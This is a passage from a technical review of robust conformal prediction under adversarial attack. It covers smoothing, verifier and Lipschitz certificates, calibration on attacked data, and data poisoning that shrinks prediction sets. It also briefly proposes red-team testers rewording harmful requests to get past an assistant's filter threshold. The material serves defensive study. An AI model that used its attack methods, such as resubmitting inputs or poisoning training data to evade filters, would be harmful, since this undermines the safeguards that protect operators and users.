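2. Now hold everything fixed except the noise ε on the test image. The threshold q is then a fixed number, and so are the test image x and its label y. Let A be the collection of all images on which y scores at least q. The set contains y exactly when x + ε lands in A. Call the probability of this β. By step 1, E(β) ≥ 1 − α′.
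3. The attacker moves x to x̃, at most a distance r away. The worst-case argument behind RSCP's lemma, applied downwards, gives P(x̃ + ε lands in A) ≥ L(β), where L(β) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ).
4. Average over everything that step 2 held fixed. Conformal coverage under attack is at least E(L(β)).
5. L is convex, so E(L(β)) ≥ L(E(β)) by Jensen's inequality. L is also increasing, so L(E(β)) ≥ L(1 − α′).

Conformal coverage under attack is therefore at least

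Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α′) − r/σ).

Step 5 is needed because β differs from image to image and nobody knows its distribution, only that its average is at least 1 − α′. To see that L is convex, write z for Φ⁻¹(β) and c for r/σ. The slope of L is the normal density at z − c divided by the density at z, which is

L′(β) = exp(cz − c²/2).

This slope grows with z, and z grows with β, so L has a rising slope and is therefore convex. Zargarbashi and colleagues prove the same for other kinds of noise by writing L as the maximum of a family of straight lines, which is always convex.

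Convexity also shows how pessimistic the bound is. Suppose r/σ = 0.5 and β averages 90%. If β is 100% for half of the images and 80% for the other half, coverage under attack is at least the average of 100% and 63%, or about 82%. If β is 90% for every image, the bound is 78%. RCP1 has to use the lower figure because its guarantee must hold even when all images are equally close to the threshold.

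### What the guarantee costs at each radius

An operator who wants coverage of 1 − α under attack solves the formula for the calibration level:

1 − α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + r/σ).

The table below uses σ = 0.5 and a target of 90%. Its last column gives the size of the smallest calibration set that produces a finite threshold. With n calibration examples, split conformal prediction has no finite threshold for levels above n/(n + 1), so if the operator asks for a higher level, every prediction set contains every label.

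| Radius | Guaranteed coverage if calibrated at 90% | Level needed to guarantee 90% | Calibration images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 78% | 96.3% | 26 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 98.9% | 88 |
| 0.75 | 41% | 99.73% | 369 |
| 1 | 24% | 99.95% | about 1,940 |

This explains the jump to all ten CIFAR-10 labels at radius 0.75. That test had about 205 calibration images, but RCP1 needs 369. More labelled images would help, but not more model runs.

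On ImageNet, also with σ = 0.5, RCP1 produced these results on clean images:

| Radius | Average set size | Sets with at most one label | Sets with at most five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 34.0 | 8.2% | 28.8% |
| 0.5 | 98.5 | 3.6% | 16.0% |
| 0.75 | 275.2 | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% |

The failure at radius 1 probably has the same cause as the one on CIFAR-10, although the paper doesn't explain it. Its description of the experiments implies 5,000 calibration images, enough for a finite threshold. But coverage varied between runs about as much as it would with 1,000 calibration images, which is too few for a finite threshold.

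The average of 34 labels at radius 0.25 compares well with RSCP+, which at that radius returned 59 labels with 256 runs and 10 with 1,024, after Yan and colleagues had transformed its scores. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of about 0.12, RCP1 with σ = 0.25 returned 2.65 labels, and RSCP+ with 256 runs returned 2.29. Yan and colleagues also had far more labelled images on CIFAR-10. They used 5,250 for tuning and calibration, a number Zargarbashi and Bojchevski call unrealistic.

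These averages are less encouraging for a system that acts only on single-label sets, which would accept at most 8.2% of clean ImageNet images at radius 0.25. If it accepted a similar share under attack, the bound α/φ on selective risk would be 10% divided by 8.2%, which is above 100% and therefore uninformative.

RCP1's main advantage is speed. Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested a much larger model, which removes noise from the image with a diffusion model and then classifies it. One run on each of 1,000 ImageNet images took 33 seconds on a single graphics card, and 128 runs took 71 minutes. At that rate, the 10,000 runs of the original CAS experiments would take more than five minutes per image. RCP1's sets were about as large as those of BinCP with 64 to 128 runs on the same model, so an operator with limited computing power can use it for a better network instead of repeated runs.

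The same argument can also give limits on error measures other than coverage. In one test, a model marked the parts of a street scene where a car might be, and it was allowed to miss at most 15% of car pixels on average. Keeping that limit under attacks of radius up to 0.06, with σ = 0.25, increased the marked area from 8.3% to 11.0% of the image.

### Why the noise must be fresh

Like the proof for RSCP+, step 3 treats the noise on the test image as random after the attacker has chosen x̃. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the attacker can break coverage if the noise is fixed. An attacker who knows ε knows the network will see x̃ + ε, and can search for an x̃ that makes the true label score below q on that one image. This is the ordinary attack on split conformal prediction with a known shift added to the image, and nothing in the proof limits it.

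The rest may be public. The threshold and the calibration noise are already fixed in step 2, so the bound holds even if the attacker knows both of them and every weight in the network.

RCP1's guarantee is also weaker in kind than the earlier ones. Leaving sampling error aside, whenever RSCP, CAS or BinCP covers a clean image, it also covers every version the attacker can make. RCP1 guarantees only that

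E(the lowest probability, over all x̃ in B(x), that the set for x̃ contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α,

where the probability inside is over the noise on the test image. With a 90% target, BinCP might protect nine images in ten completely and the tenth not at all. RCP1 might instead leave every image with a 10% chance of a set that omits the true label.

This matters if the attacker can try again, because each submission gets fresh noise. If an attacked image has a 60% chance of getting a set that contains its true label, and the attacker submits it five times, the chance that at least one set omits the true label is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The guarantee covers only one submission per image, so an operator who relies on it has to limit repeated attempts. Under the earlier methods, resubmitting an image that the certificate covers doesn't help the attacker, except through the small failure probability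 set aside for sampling error.

The randomness also affects honest users, because RCP1's set for a given image varies more between runs than BinCP's does. Zargarbashi and colleagues list this as RCP1's main limitation.

### Tampering with the calibration data

So far the attacker has changed only the test image. BinCP and RCP1 both assume clean calibration data. CAS has a separate guarantee for an attacker who alters up to k calibration images, each by a distance of at most r, or mislabels up to k of them.

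The defender considers every calibration set within k such changes of the one received and uses the lowest threshold that any of them would give. The clean set is among them, so this threshold is no higher than the clean set's threshold, and each prediction set contains at least the labels it would have had without the tampering. Finding the lowest threshold is an integer optimization problem, which standard software solves in a few minutes for a few hundred images.

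Counting alone gives some protection, even if k calibration scores are changed by any amount. With n calibration examples, the clean threshold is the j-th lowest score, where j is (n + 1)α rounded down. After k changes, at least j − k of the j lowest clean scores remain, so the (j − k)-th lowest score in the corrupted set can't be above the clean threshold. In the first section's example, with 999 calibration requests and α = 1%, j is 10. The operator could tolerate nine corrupted requests by using the lowest score as the threshold, but the ten in that example would leave no finite threshold.

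CAS can go further because a limited change to an image can change its smoothed score by only a limited amount. With a 90% coverage target on CIFAR-10 and three altered calibration images, the sets averaged about 1.8 labels at a radius of either 0.12 or 0.25. When the attacker could alter every calibration image, the sets averaged 3.2 labels at radius 0.12 and 7.3 at radius 0.25.

One wrong calibration label reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction from 89.7% to 87.2%, and two reduced it to 85.9%. The corrected threshold restored coverage to 90%, but the average set grew from 1.41 labels to 1.58 with one wrong label and 1.62 with two. By the counting argument, changing one of n calibration images should lower coverage by about 1/(n + 1). A loss of 2.5 percentage points therefore implies about 40 calibration images, fewer than the 100 to 150 that the paper gives for its experiments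 in general. With 1,000 images, one wrong label would reduce coverage by about 0.1 points.

A defender can combine this guarantee with protection against altered test images, but the sets become larger. The guarantee does not depend on how the defender obtains the limits on each score, so tighter limits could replace those from CAS.

An attacker can also poison the training data instead of the calibration set. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction*, did this to change the size of the prediction sets for chosen target images. Their attacker has no access to the victim's network or training data, but trains a comparable network on similar data. The attacker estimates how replacing some training images with altered copies would shift the network's parameters, then picks the alterations that best shrink the targets' sets without changing any pixel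 value by more than 16/255.

With 2% of the training images poisoned, the average set for the CIFAR-10 targets shrank by 48%, from 2.0 labels to just over one. Random changes of the same size shrank it by less than 32%. Three existing defences against poisoning weakened the attack, but the sets still shrank by 34% to 39% with the simplest score. With RSCP, the sets shrank by 49%. This is unsurprising, because a smoothing certificate limits how far scores move when the test image changes, and it holds equally for a network trained on poisoned data.

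The conformal guarantee also holds under this attack, because the calibration and test images are clean and exchangeable. Coverage stays near 90% on average, so an operator who monitors it sees nothing wrong. But a system that defers whenever a set has several labels would act alone on almost all the targets. The attack's objective rewards keeping the true label in the set, so these results mostly show unwarranted confidence in correct answers. Li and colleagues write that the same method could remove any chosen label, including the correct one. That version would be more dangerous to an operator who acts on single-label sets.

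## Certificates that need no random noise

A defender who knows the network's weights, or can choose what the network receives as input, can limit an attack's effect without adding random noise. In this section s(x, y) is again a nonconformity score, so the attacker tries to raise the true label's score above the threshold q. The defender can calculate a limit on that rise for each input, build the network so that one limit holds for every input, or score only the parts of an input that the attacker can't change.

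### Bounding a network's outputs over a ball

A neural-network verifier computes lower and upper bounds on each of the network's outputs over a ball of inputs. Jeary and colleagues used such bounds to build VRCP (Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction).

The simplest verifiers pass intervals through the network, layer by layer. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, two neurons both output x, and a third subtracts one from the other. The third neuron's output is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the first two as independent and gives a range of −1 to 1. The next layer starts from that inflated range, so the bounds get looser with depth. A verifier called CROWN encloses each neuron's output between two linear functions of the inputs, so the two x terms in this example cancel. Exact verifiers are too slow for large networks.

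VRCP's nonconformity score is one minus the label's probability. Like CAS, VRCP can allow for the attacker either at test time or during calibration. The test-time variant keeps the ordinary threshold q. For each label, the verifier finds an upper limit on the probability the network could give that label anywhere in the ball around the received input x̃. The prediction set includes the label if one minus that limit is at most q.

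Suppose q is 0.85 and a label has a probability of 0.10 on the received image x̃. Its score is 0.90, so ordinary conformal prediction would leave it out. If the verifier's upper limit on the label's probability across the ball around x̃ is 0.18, the score could be as low as 0.82, so the label stays in. Coverage holds as in RSCP because the clean image x is in that ball.

The calibration-time variant, like CAS, sets the threshold from worst-case calibration scores, which here are the verifier's upper limits. An operator has to recalibrate to change the radius, whereas the test-time variant can use a different radius for every input.

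VRCP works with any norm that the verifier supports. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski show that smoothing can also go beyond the ℓ₂ distance used so far, because other kinds of noise cover ℓ₁ changes and flipped bits. VRCP has a clearer advantage with the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any pixel value. With a limit of 0.001 on CIFAR-10, the test-time variant had 94.7% coverage under attack with 2.26 labels per set, compared with 87.2% and 1.74 for ordinary conformal prediction. But 0.001 is about a quarter of a brightness step (1/255), and the usual limit in tests of robust classifiers, 8/255, is about 31 times larger.

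VRCP also handles regression, where the prediction is an interval of numbers. In one simulated game, a network used the players' starting positions to predict a range for the total reward. Changes of up to 0.04 per input value reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction to 74.5%, below the 90% target. VRCP's test-time variant covered 98.5%, with intervals 74% longer.

### Verification and smoothing on the same networks

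Jeary and colleagues compared VRCP with RSCP+, which used 1,024 noisy copies per image, on the same networks and over 50 random splits of the data. The attack moved each image by an ℓ₂ distance of up to 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The table gives the average set size, then conformal coverage under attack, for a 90% target.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
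|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 1.72 / 87.8% | 6.7 / 89.0% | 38.2 / 88.6% |
| RSCP+ | 10 / 100% | 100 / 100% | 200 / 100% |
| RSCP+ with PTT | 8.36 / 98.3% | 26.4 / 92.5% | 90.6 / 93.1% |
| VRCP, test-time | 4.45 / 98.6% | 22.5 / 97.1% | 72.5 / 95.8% |
| VRCP, calibration-time | 5.02 / 99.5% | 23.7 / 98.3% | 77.8 / 96.5% |

These attacks are very weak. A distance of 0.03, spread evenly over a CIFAR image, changes each pixel value by about a seventh of a brightness step. Ordinary coverage was only one or two points below its target. On CIFAR-10, VRCP made up a shortfall of about two points, but its sets were more than two and a half times as large. Coverage of 98.6% or more suggests that the verifier's limits were much looser than necessary.

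RSCP+ with PTT, the transformation that thins out scores near the threshold, has larger sets on average than VRCP in every column. However, depending on the held-out examples used to fit the transformation, it returned either useful sets or every label. The means and confidence intervals for CIFAR-100 are consistent with about nine of the 50 splits giving all 100 labels and the rest averaging about 10, less than half of VRCP's 22.5. For the splits that worked, the same calculation gives an average of about 3.5 labels on CIFAR-10, where only a quarter of them did, and 43 on TinyImageNet. VRCP was therefore more reliable, but smoothing gave smaller sets when it worked. Smoothing was also at a disadvantage because these networks had not been trained on noisy images.

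Verification was slower than smoothing on two of the three datasets. It took 0.5 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 seconds on the larger CIFAR-100 network, while smoothing took 0.09 seconds on both. On TinyImageNet, Jeary and colleagues switched to a faster, looser verifier, which took 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.24 for smoothing. The calibration-time variant runs the verifier only once per calibration image. For 4,500 images, that takes about 38 minutes on CIFAR-10 and nine hours on CIFAR-100. Each test image then requires one ordinary run. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe verifiers as an efficient alternative to repeated noisy runs, but limited to simpler models and small radii.

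### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, avoid the verifier by constraining the network during training. They keep each layer's weights close to orthogonal, so that no layer, and therefore no chain of layers, can increase the distance between two inputs. This makes the network 1-Lipschitz, so moving the image by a distance ε changes each raw output f_y by at most ε.

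Their method, lip-rcp, uses the score

s(x, y) = 1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−(f_y(x) − b)/T)),

where b and T are constants that the operator chooses. The S-shaped curve has a maximum slope of 1/(4T), so an attacker can change the score by at most ε/(4T). Adding this amount to the threshold restores the guarantee, just as RSCP adds ε/σ. But here the limit comes from the weights, so there is no sampling error, and each image needs only one run. An attacker also gains nothing by learning a random seed or submitting the same image again.

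Massena and colleagues give a tighter version too. The score falls as f_y rises, so s ≤ q is the same as f_y ≥ t for some number t. Since the attacker can lower f_y by at most ε, the certified set is

{ y : f_y(x̃) ≥ t − ε },

and b and T no longer matter. A softmax score would be harder to bound this way, because the attacker might lower one output and raise all the others at once. On one CIFAR-10 network at radius 0.03, certified sets averaged 2.38 labels with softmax and 1.72 with the score above.

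Massena and colleagues compared methods on a single network with 10.7 million parameters, again on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.03. The target was 90% coverage.

| Method | Average set size | Coverage | Time per test run |
|---|---|---|---|
| lip-rcp | 1.89 | 92.8% | 10 seconds |
| CAS, 1,024 noisy copies | 2.30 | 94.6% | 2,615 seconds |
| VRCP with CROWN | – | – | out of memory |

The speed advantage of lip-rcp is convincing, but its advantage in set size may not hold in other comparisons. Massena and colleagues used a network built for lip-rcp and didn't tune the noise level for CAS, whose sets grow quickly when it uses fewer than about 2,000 noisy copies. They also didn't test BinCP or RCP1, which need far fewer runs. Lip-rcp is fast enough for large problems, but its sets are not yet very informative. On ImageNet at radius 0.02, it took 0.012 seconds per image and returned 111 of the 1,000 labels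 on average.

The constraint can also reduce accuracy. If two images of different classes are close together, a 1-Lipschitz network can't give them very different outputs. One of the CIFAR-10 networks classified only 72.6% of images correctly, and its sets averaged 2.07 labels even without an allowance for test-time attacks. The method covers only ℓ₂ changes, and Massena and colleagues leave larger radii to future work. Standard attention layers, which most language models use, have no global Lipschitz constant, so the method doesn't apply to them.

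Massena and colleagues also found a mistake in Gendler and colleagues' theorem on how far an attack could reduce coverage at the ordinary threshold. The mistake is that the theorem's lower limit on coverage varies with the calibration data. Massena and colleagues instead take m fresh examples, count how many keep their true label in the set even at the worst possible score, and apply a binomial correction. With 5,000 fresh images and a 0.01% chance of failure, a count of 4,250 (85%) would guarantee coverage of about 82%. The guarantee holds for every radius at once, because the correction divides the chance of failure among up to m − 1 radii.

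### Scoring only what the attacker can't change

Some inputs have parts that an attacker can't change. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) uses this to detect attacks on computer networks. The detector is a language model that reads a description of a flow (a record of the traffic between two machines) and sorts it into one of five classes. Someone hiding an intrusion can change the number of packets they send, for example, but supposedly not the replies.

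Let O(x) contain every version of the flow x that the attacker can produce, and let φ(x) be the part of the description that the model scores. Li's theorem requires that

φ(x′) = φ(x) for every x′ in O(x).

The model then receives the same text before and after the attack, so it computes the same scores and returns the same prediction set. This holds for every flow, even if the attacker knows the weights, the threshold and the true label. The set still omits the true label as often as it would without an attack, up to α on average.

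Li relates this to the other certificates through an identity. Let S be the true label's clean score and G the most that the attacker can raise it. The coverage lost to the strongest possible attack is

P(q − G < S ≤ q),

the share of inputs whose score is close enough to the threshold for the attacker to push it over. VRCP and lip-rcp put a limit on G, while an unalterable representation makes it zero.

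Removing only the fields that the attacker controls is not enough, because other fields may be calculated from them, as packet rate is from packet count. Li's procedure therefore makes random changes to the controllable fields of sample flows, recalculates the other fields and discards every field that changes. It can miss a dependence that none of the random changes reveals.

Li tested this on RT-IoT2022, a collection of traffic from internet-connected devices, with three language models and a 95% coverage target. The attacker tried 20 random changes per flow and used the one that most reduced the model's confidence in the true label. With all 20 fields in the description, the models classified over 99% of clean flows correctly. Under attack, they classified only 5% to 12% correctly, and coverage fell below 1%. With only the five fields that the procedure kept, the attack had no effect.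 Accuracy was between 85.7% and 92.2%, and the sets averaged 1.10 to 1.44 labels.

The attack was bound to fail, because the simulated attacker could change only the listed fields and those calculated from them. The experiment confirms that the software works as intended, but it doesn't show that real attackers are so limited. The five fields are the flow's duration and four properties of the replies: the number of packets, the amount of data, the number of packets with a certain flag and the initial window size. An attacker can lengthen a flow by pausing between packets, and Li's introduction lists durations among the features that adversaries influence. Sending more requests will also usually bring back more replies. If an attacker can alter any of these fields, the theorem no longer covers this detector, and removing more fields would probably lower its accuracy further.

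A less strict version did better in practice. Li removed only the controllable fields and kept those calculated from them. One model then classified 94.2% of clean flows and 93.2% of attacked ones correctly, compared with 85.7% for the same model on the five fields. Coverage fell by 0.5 to 1 point. A more thorough search than 20 random changes might have done more damage. Neither version would do much to help the assistant in the first section, because the sender writes every word of the request.

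### Guarding against a list of known attacks

Carlevaro, Oneto and colleagues (2025) object in *Provably Efficient and Robust Conformal Prediction under a Realistic Threat Model* that verification guards against every point in the ball, including points that no practical attack could find. Finding the worst point is NP-hard in general, so real attackers use approximate searches. In their threat model, the attacker knows everything about the classifier but can use only attacks from a known list, with known settings.

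The defender runs every attack on the list against each calibration image and keeps the attacked version that gives the true label the lowest probability. The defender then sets the threshold from the scores of these images. The proof is the same as for VRCP's calibration-time variant, with the worst point in the ball replaced by the worst result from the listed attacks. The method needs no verifier, so it works for networks of any size, and each test image takes one ordinary run of the network.

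For a given network and score, the sets can't be smaller than ordinary conformal sets, because the attacks only raise the calibration scores. They also can't be larger than those of VRCP's calibration-time variant, because an attack can't produce a score above the verifier's limit. Yet on TinyImageNet, Carlevaro and colleagues report an average of 12.3 labels, compared with 35.9 for ordinary conformal prediction and 77.8 for the VRCP variant, so something other than the threshold must have differed between the tests. On the same images, the average should be between about 36 and 78.

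A single image in the ball with an output outside the verifier's limits would refute a guarantee that covers every point in the ball, though Carlevaro and colleagues also argue that such guarantees are unfalsifiable. Their own threat model makes more realistic assumptions about what attackers can compute than about what they will choose to do. If the list contains a 100-step attack, the resulting guarantee does not cover the same attack with 200 steps, or one designed for this defence. Carlevaro and colleagues accept that the guarantee does not cover a new attack until someone discovers it and the operator recalibrates.

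The size of the prediction sets can depend heavily on which attacks are listed. On a robust CIFAR-10 network at radius 0.5, sets averaged 1.00 label when the list contained only projected gradient descent and 1.92 when it contained only the Carlini-Wagner attack, another standard method. An operator who listed only projected gradient descent would probably have set the threshold too low for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

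## Calibrating on attacked data

Carlevaro and colleagues attacked their calibration images before using them to set the threshold. The simplest version of this idea uses a single attack. If attackers later use the same one, every test image has gone through the same steps as the calibration images. The scores are then exchangeable again, so ordinary conformal prediction reaches its target coverage without needing a limit on how far the attack can move a score.

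A defender can calibrate on any attack they can run, including attacks on text. The assistant's operator could have a language model reword 999 harmful requests to raise κ, then set θ just above the 990th lowest of the resulting scores. At most 1% of later harmful requests would score above θ, provided their senders used the same rewording. But if the rewording raises κ a lot, θ will be so high that few benign requests score above it either.

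The method can also handle much larger changes than the certificates can. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, attacked both calibration and test images with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. On a CIFAR image this can be an ℓ₂ distance of 1.74, about 14 times the radius in the RSCP tests. The prediction sets contained nearly every label when the networks were trained ordinarily. They averaged 2.5 labels on CIFAR-10 and 14.3 on CIFAR-100 with adversarial training, and coverage was above its 90% target. VRCP's CIFAR-10 sets were about as large for changes about a thirtieth the size, though on a different network.

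As with selective risk, the network with the highest accuracy under attack isn't always the best choice. Training with MART raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-100 images from 24.9% to 27.4%, but it also increased the average prediction set from 14.3 labels to 15.3. Liu and colleagues therefore gave more weight in training to images whose true label ranked high but not first. The top guess on these images is wrong, but a small set can still include the true label. This reduced the average CIFAR-100 set to 11.6 labels.

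### When the real attack is weaker or stronger

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, study what happens if the defender misjudges the attack's strength. They calibrate at strength ε_cal, test at strength ε_test, and give a theorem comparing the two.

To a first approximation, an attack of strength ε lowers the true label's probability by ε times its slope. Calibrating on attacked images lowers the probability a label needs to enter the set by about c · ε_cal, where c is the average slope near the threshold. The test attack lowers the true label's probability by about c · ε_test. If the test attack is stronger, the images that lose their true label are those whose probability was within c · (ε_test − ε_cal) of the cut-off. With d for the density of true-label probabilities there,

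coverage ≈ 1 − α − d · c · (ε_test − ε_cal).

Coverage therefore rises with the calibration strength and falls with the test strength. It stays within β of the target as long as ε_test is within β/(d · c) of ε_cal. A stronger calibration attack shifts this range of test strengths upwards without widening it. The preprint's formula has 2(ε_test − ε_cal) in place of the last bracket, because its proof includes the difference between the strengths twice. The correct range is twice as wide as the one in the preprint's second theorem.

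Results for a vision transformer (an image network) on CIFAR-10 fit the corrected formula well. The network was adversarially trained at 4/255, and the calibration strength was 8/255. Coverage fell from 93.6% at a test strength of 2/255 to 86.1% at 14/255, about 0.6 points per 1/255. At that rate, a tolerance of two points should allow test strengths from about 5/255 to 11/255. Measured coverage was between 88% and 92% from 6/255 to 11/255. With calibration at 16/255, coverage was in that band from 14/255 to 20/255.

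This is an approximation for small attacks, and d and c depend on the network and the attack. The preprint's abstract states that coverage will stay within any chosen band over a range of attack strengths. The abstract of the conference version of *Ensuring Calibration Robustness* (ICML 2026) states only that coverage can stay within a band.

### Smaller sets from networks that recognise the attack

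Qian and Xing also argue that adversarial training makes the sets smaller. Suppose the network gives the true label probability P and divides the rest at random among the K − 1 wrong labels. If q is the threshold on the nonconformity score, a wrong label needs a probability of at least 1 − q to enter the set, and the expected number that do is

(K − 1) · (1 − (1 − q)/(1 − P))^(K − 2).

With ten classes, P = 0.2 and q = 0.97, this gives 6.6 wrong labels. If adversarial training raises P to 0.5 and lowers q to 0.90, it gives 1.5. (The preprint gets the direction of two inequalities wrong, but the errors cancel.)

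The table shows the CIFAR-10 results with calibration at 8/255.

| Strength in training | Average set, test at 8/255 | Coverage, test at 2/255 | Coverage, test at 8/255 | Coverage, test at 14/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.97 | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% |
| 4/255 | 4.38 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% |
| 8/255 | 2.71 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| 12/255 | 1.11 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| 16/255 | 1.46 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% |

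The sets do shrink, but the last two rows contradict the theorem on coverage. These networks have higher coverage when the test attack is stronger, and at 2/255 they lose a fifth or more of their coverage. The effect of calibrating on a stronger attack is also reversed. For the network trained at 16/255 and tested at 10/255, raising the calibration strength from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered coverage from 92.2% to 87.1%. Qian and Xing nevertheless write that the results for all models and datasets agree with their theorems.

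The likely cause is the attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It changes every pixel value by ε in a single step, in the direction that makes the true label less likely. Because the step depends on the true label, it can leave a pattern that reveals the label, and a network trained on such images can learn to use that pattern. When calibrated and tested at 16/255, the network trained at 12/255 had 89.9% coverage with sets that averaged 1.03 labels, so its top guess must usually have been right. Liu and colleagues' adversarially trained networks classified only about half of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255.

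The failure matters in practice because an attacker limited to 8/255 can also use 2/255, so calibrating at the limit doesn't protect against every attack within it. The weakest attack tested was 2/255, and the trend suggests that coverage could be even lower on unattacked images, which are most of what an operator sees.

Adversarial training helped less on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset. Prediction sets contained an average of 160 of the 200 labels without it, 137 with training at 4/255, and 178 with training at 8/255.

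### A game between attacks and networks

A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can calibrate on several. Luo, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging*, model the problem as a zero-sum game. The attacker picks FGSM, projected gradient descent (PGD), the Carlini-Wagner attack, SPSA (which estimates gradients from queries), or no attack. The defender picks an ordinary network, one trained against FGSM, PGD or SPSA, or one of two combinations of these networks. The attacker tries to maximize the average size of the prediction sets, and the defender tries to minimize it.

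For each network, the defender calibrates on all five versions of the calibration images and keeps the highest of the five thresholds. This threshold is at least as high as the one calibrated for whichever attack the attacker uses, so coverage reaches its target and the attacker can only make the sets larger.

These are some of the payoffs for PathMNIST, a collection of colon-tissue images in nine classes:

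| Network trained against | No attack | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.22 | 2.96 | 2.99 | 2.92 | 2.92 |
| PGD | 2.10 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 3.53 | 3.49 |
| SPSA | 2.38 | 2.85 | 2.76 | 2.62 | 2.64 |

The smallest worst-case set size is 2.85 labels, which the SPSA-trained network has under FGSM. Neither the defender nor the attacker can do better by switching, since every other network has larger sets under FGSM and every other attack produces smaller sets on this network. Luo and colleagues allow the defender to pick networks at random, but the best strategy is often a single network, as it is here.

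The network with the best worst-case result can be a poor choice for everyday use. On TissueMNIST, a dataset of kidney cell images in eight classes, the ordinary network has the smallest worst-case sets, averaging 5.92 labels. But on unattacked images its sets average 4.45 labels, compared with 2.67 for the FGSM-trained network. The game counts "no attack" as one of the attacker's moves, although nearly every image in a hospital would be unattacked.

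The conservative threshold's guarantee holds against an attacker who uses one of the five options throughout or mixes them at random, but not against one who tries all five on each image and submits the most damaging result. With a 90% target, the prediction sets may miss the true label on a different tenth of the images under each option, so coverage could fall to 50%. Carlevaro and colleagues' method provides a guarantee against this attacker because it keeps the most damaging version of each calibration image.

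With a plain conformal score, coverage was at least 89.1% in every test of the conservative threshold. Coverage was much lower with some other scores. With RSCP's smoothed score, it was only 56.3% (standard error 1.3 points) on PathMNIST for the ordinary network under PGD. The theorem rules out a shortfall of that size for an attack included in the list, so calibration and testing must have differed in some way.

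### Covering most changes instead of all

The defender can also calibrate on random changes. Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, replace "for every change in the ball" with an average over changes drawn from a known distribution:

P(true label is in the set for x + ε) ≥ 1 − α,

where the probability covers both the image and the random change ε. Their algorithm, aPRCP, uses two quantiles:

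1. Choose a margin s between 0 and α, and let α̃ = 1 − (1 − α)/(1 − α + s).
2. For each calibration image, compute the true label's score under many random changes, and find the value that a share 1 − α̃ of these scores don't exceed.
3. Treat these values as ordinary nonconformity scores and calibrate at the level 1 − α + s.

With α = 10% and s = 5%, α̃ is 5.3%. At least 95% of images then keep their true label under at least 94.7% of the changes, and the product of the two shares is 90%. (This leaves aside the error from estimating each quantile with a limited number of changes.)

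A defender who wants only average protection can apply one random change to each calibration image and run ordinary split conformal prediction, which is how RCP1 begins. The two quantiles also show how the protection is spread across images. In tests with random changes, aPRCP's sets on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet had about 20 fewer labels than RSCP's.

A guarantee that covers "most changes" offers weak protection against someone who looks for the exceptions. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, and if the score is roughly linear nearby, a random change typically moves the score only about 1/55 as far as the most damaging change of the same size. An attacker's chosen changes can all fall within the 5.3% that the guarantee doesn't cover.

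Ghosh and colleagues prove a second theorem for cases where the distribution of changes at test time differs from the one used in calibration. The theorem subtracts the difference between the two distributions from α̃, so with a 90% target the difference must be below 10%. If an attacker always picks the most damaging change, the distribution of those changes differs almost completely from the random one.

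### Attacks outside the calibration set

The threshold doesn't cover a new attack, as Carlevaro and colleagues acknowledge. These experiments do little to show how far coverage would fall under one. Qian and Xing used FGSM for training, calibration and testing, and varied only its strength. The "unknown" attack in Luo and colleagues' tests was always one of the five used for calibration. Their algorithm for the game also computes each attack on the ordinary network, so no attack is aimed at the specially trained networks. Liu and colleagues used the same attack for calibration and testing, which they name as a limitation.

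Ghosh and colleagues came closest to testing an unforeseen attack. They ran aPRCP on images attacked with PGD and reported coverage within two points of the 90% target, compared with below 80% for ordinary conformal prediction. But they tested ordinary conformal prediction against standard PGD and aPRCP against a version adapted to smoothed classifiers, even though aPRCP doesn't smooth its scores. An attack aimed at the network aPRCP uses would probably have reduced its coverage more.

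Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of attack matters. For standard adversarial training on CIFAR-100, prediction sets averaged 14.3 labels when the researchers calibrated and tested with AutoAttack, and 23.8 when they used 100-step PGD at the same strength. As with classifiers that may abstain, PGD did more harm than AutoAttack, so a threshold set with AutoAttack would probably be too low for PGD.

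None of the four papers tested an attack designed to beat the threshold. The defender can't fully simulate one during calibration, because the threshold doesn't exist until calibration ends, but they can test the threshold afterwards on fresh examples. The assistant's operator could fix θ, reveal it to a team of testers and have them reword 1,000 new harmful requests to get past it. If none got through, the true rate of successful attacks would be below 0.69% with 99.9% confidence, by the binomial formula from the first section. That figure would apply only to the testers' method of rewording, and the operator would need a new test for a better method.

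## Certifying the decision to accept a prediction

Certified prediction sets are poorly suited to a system that must act on one answer. At radius 0.25, RCP1 returned at most one label for only 8.2% of clean ImageNet images. The system could instead check whether an attack might have changed its top prediction, and accept the prediction if not. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) introduced ProxC (Proxy Certificate), which makes this check with one run of the network. ProxC accepts some changed predictions, but limits how often this happens.

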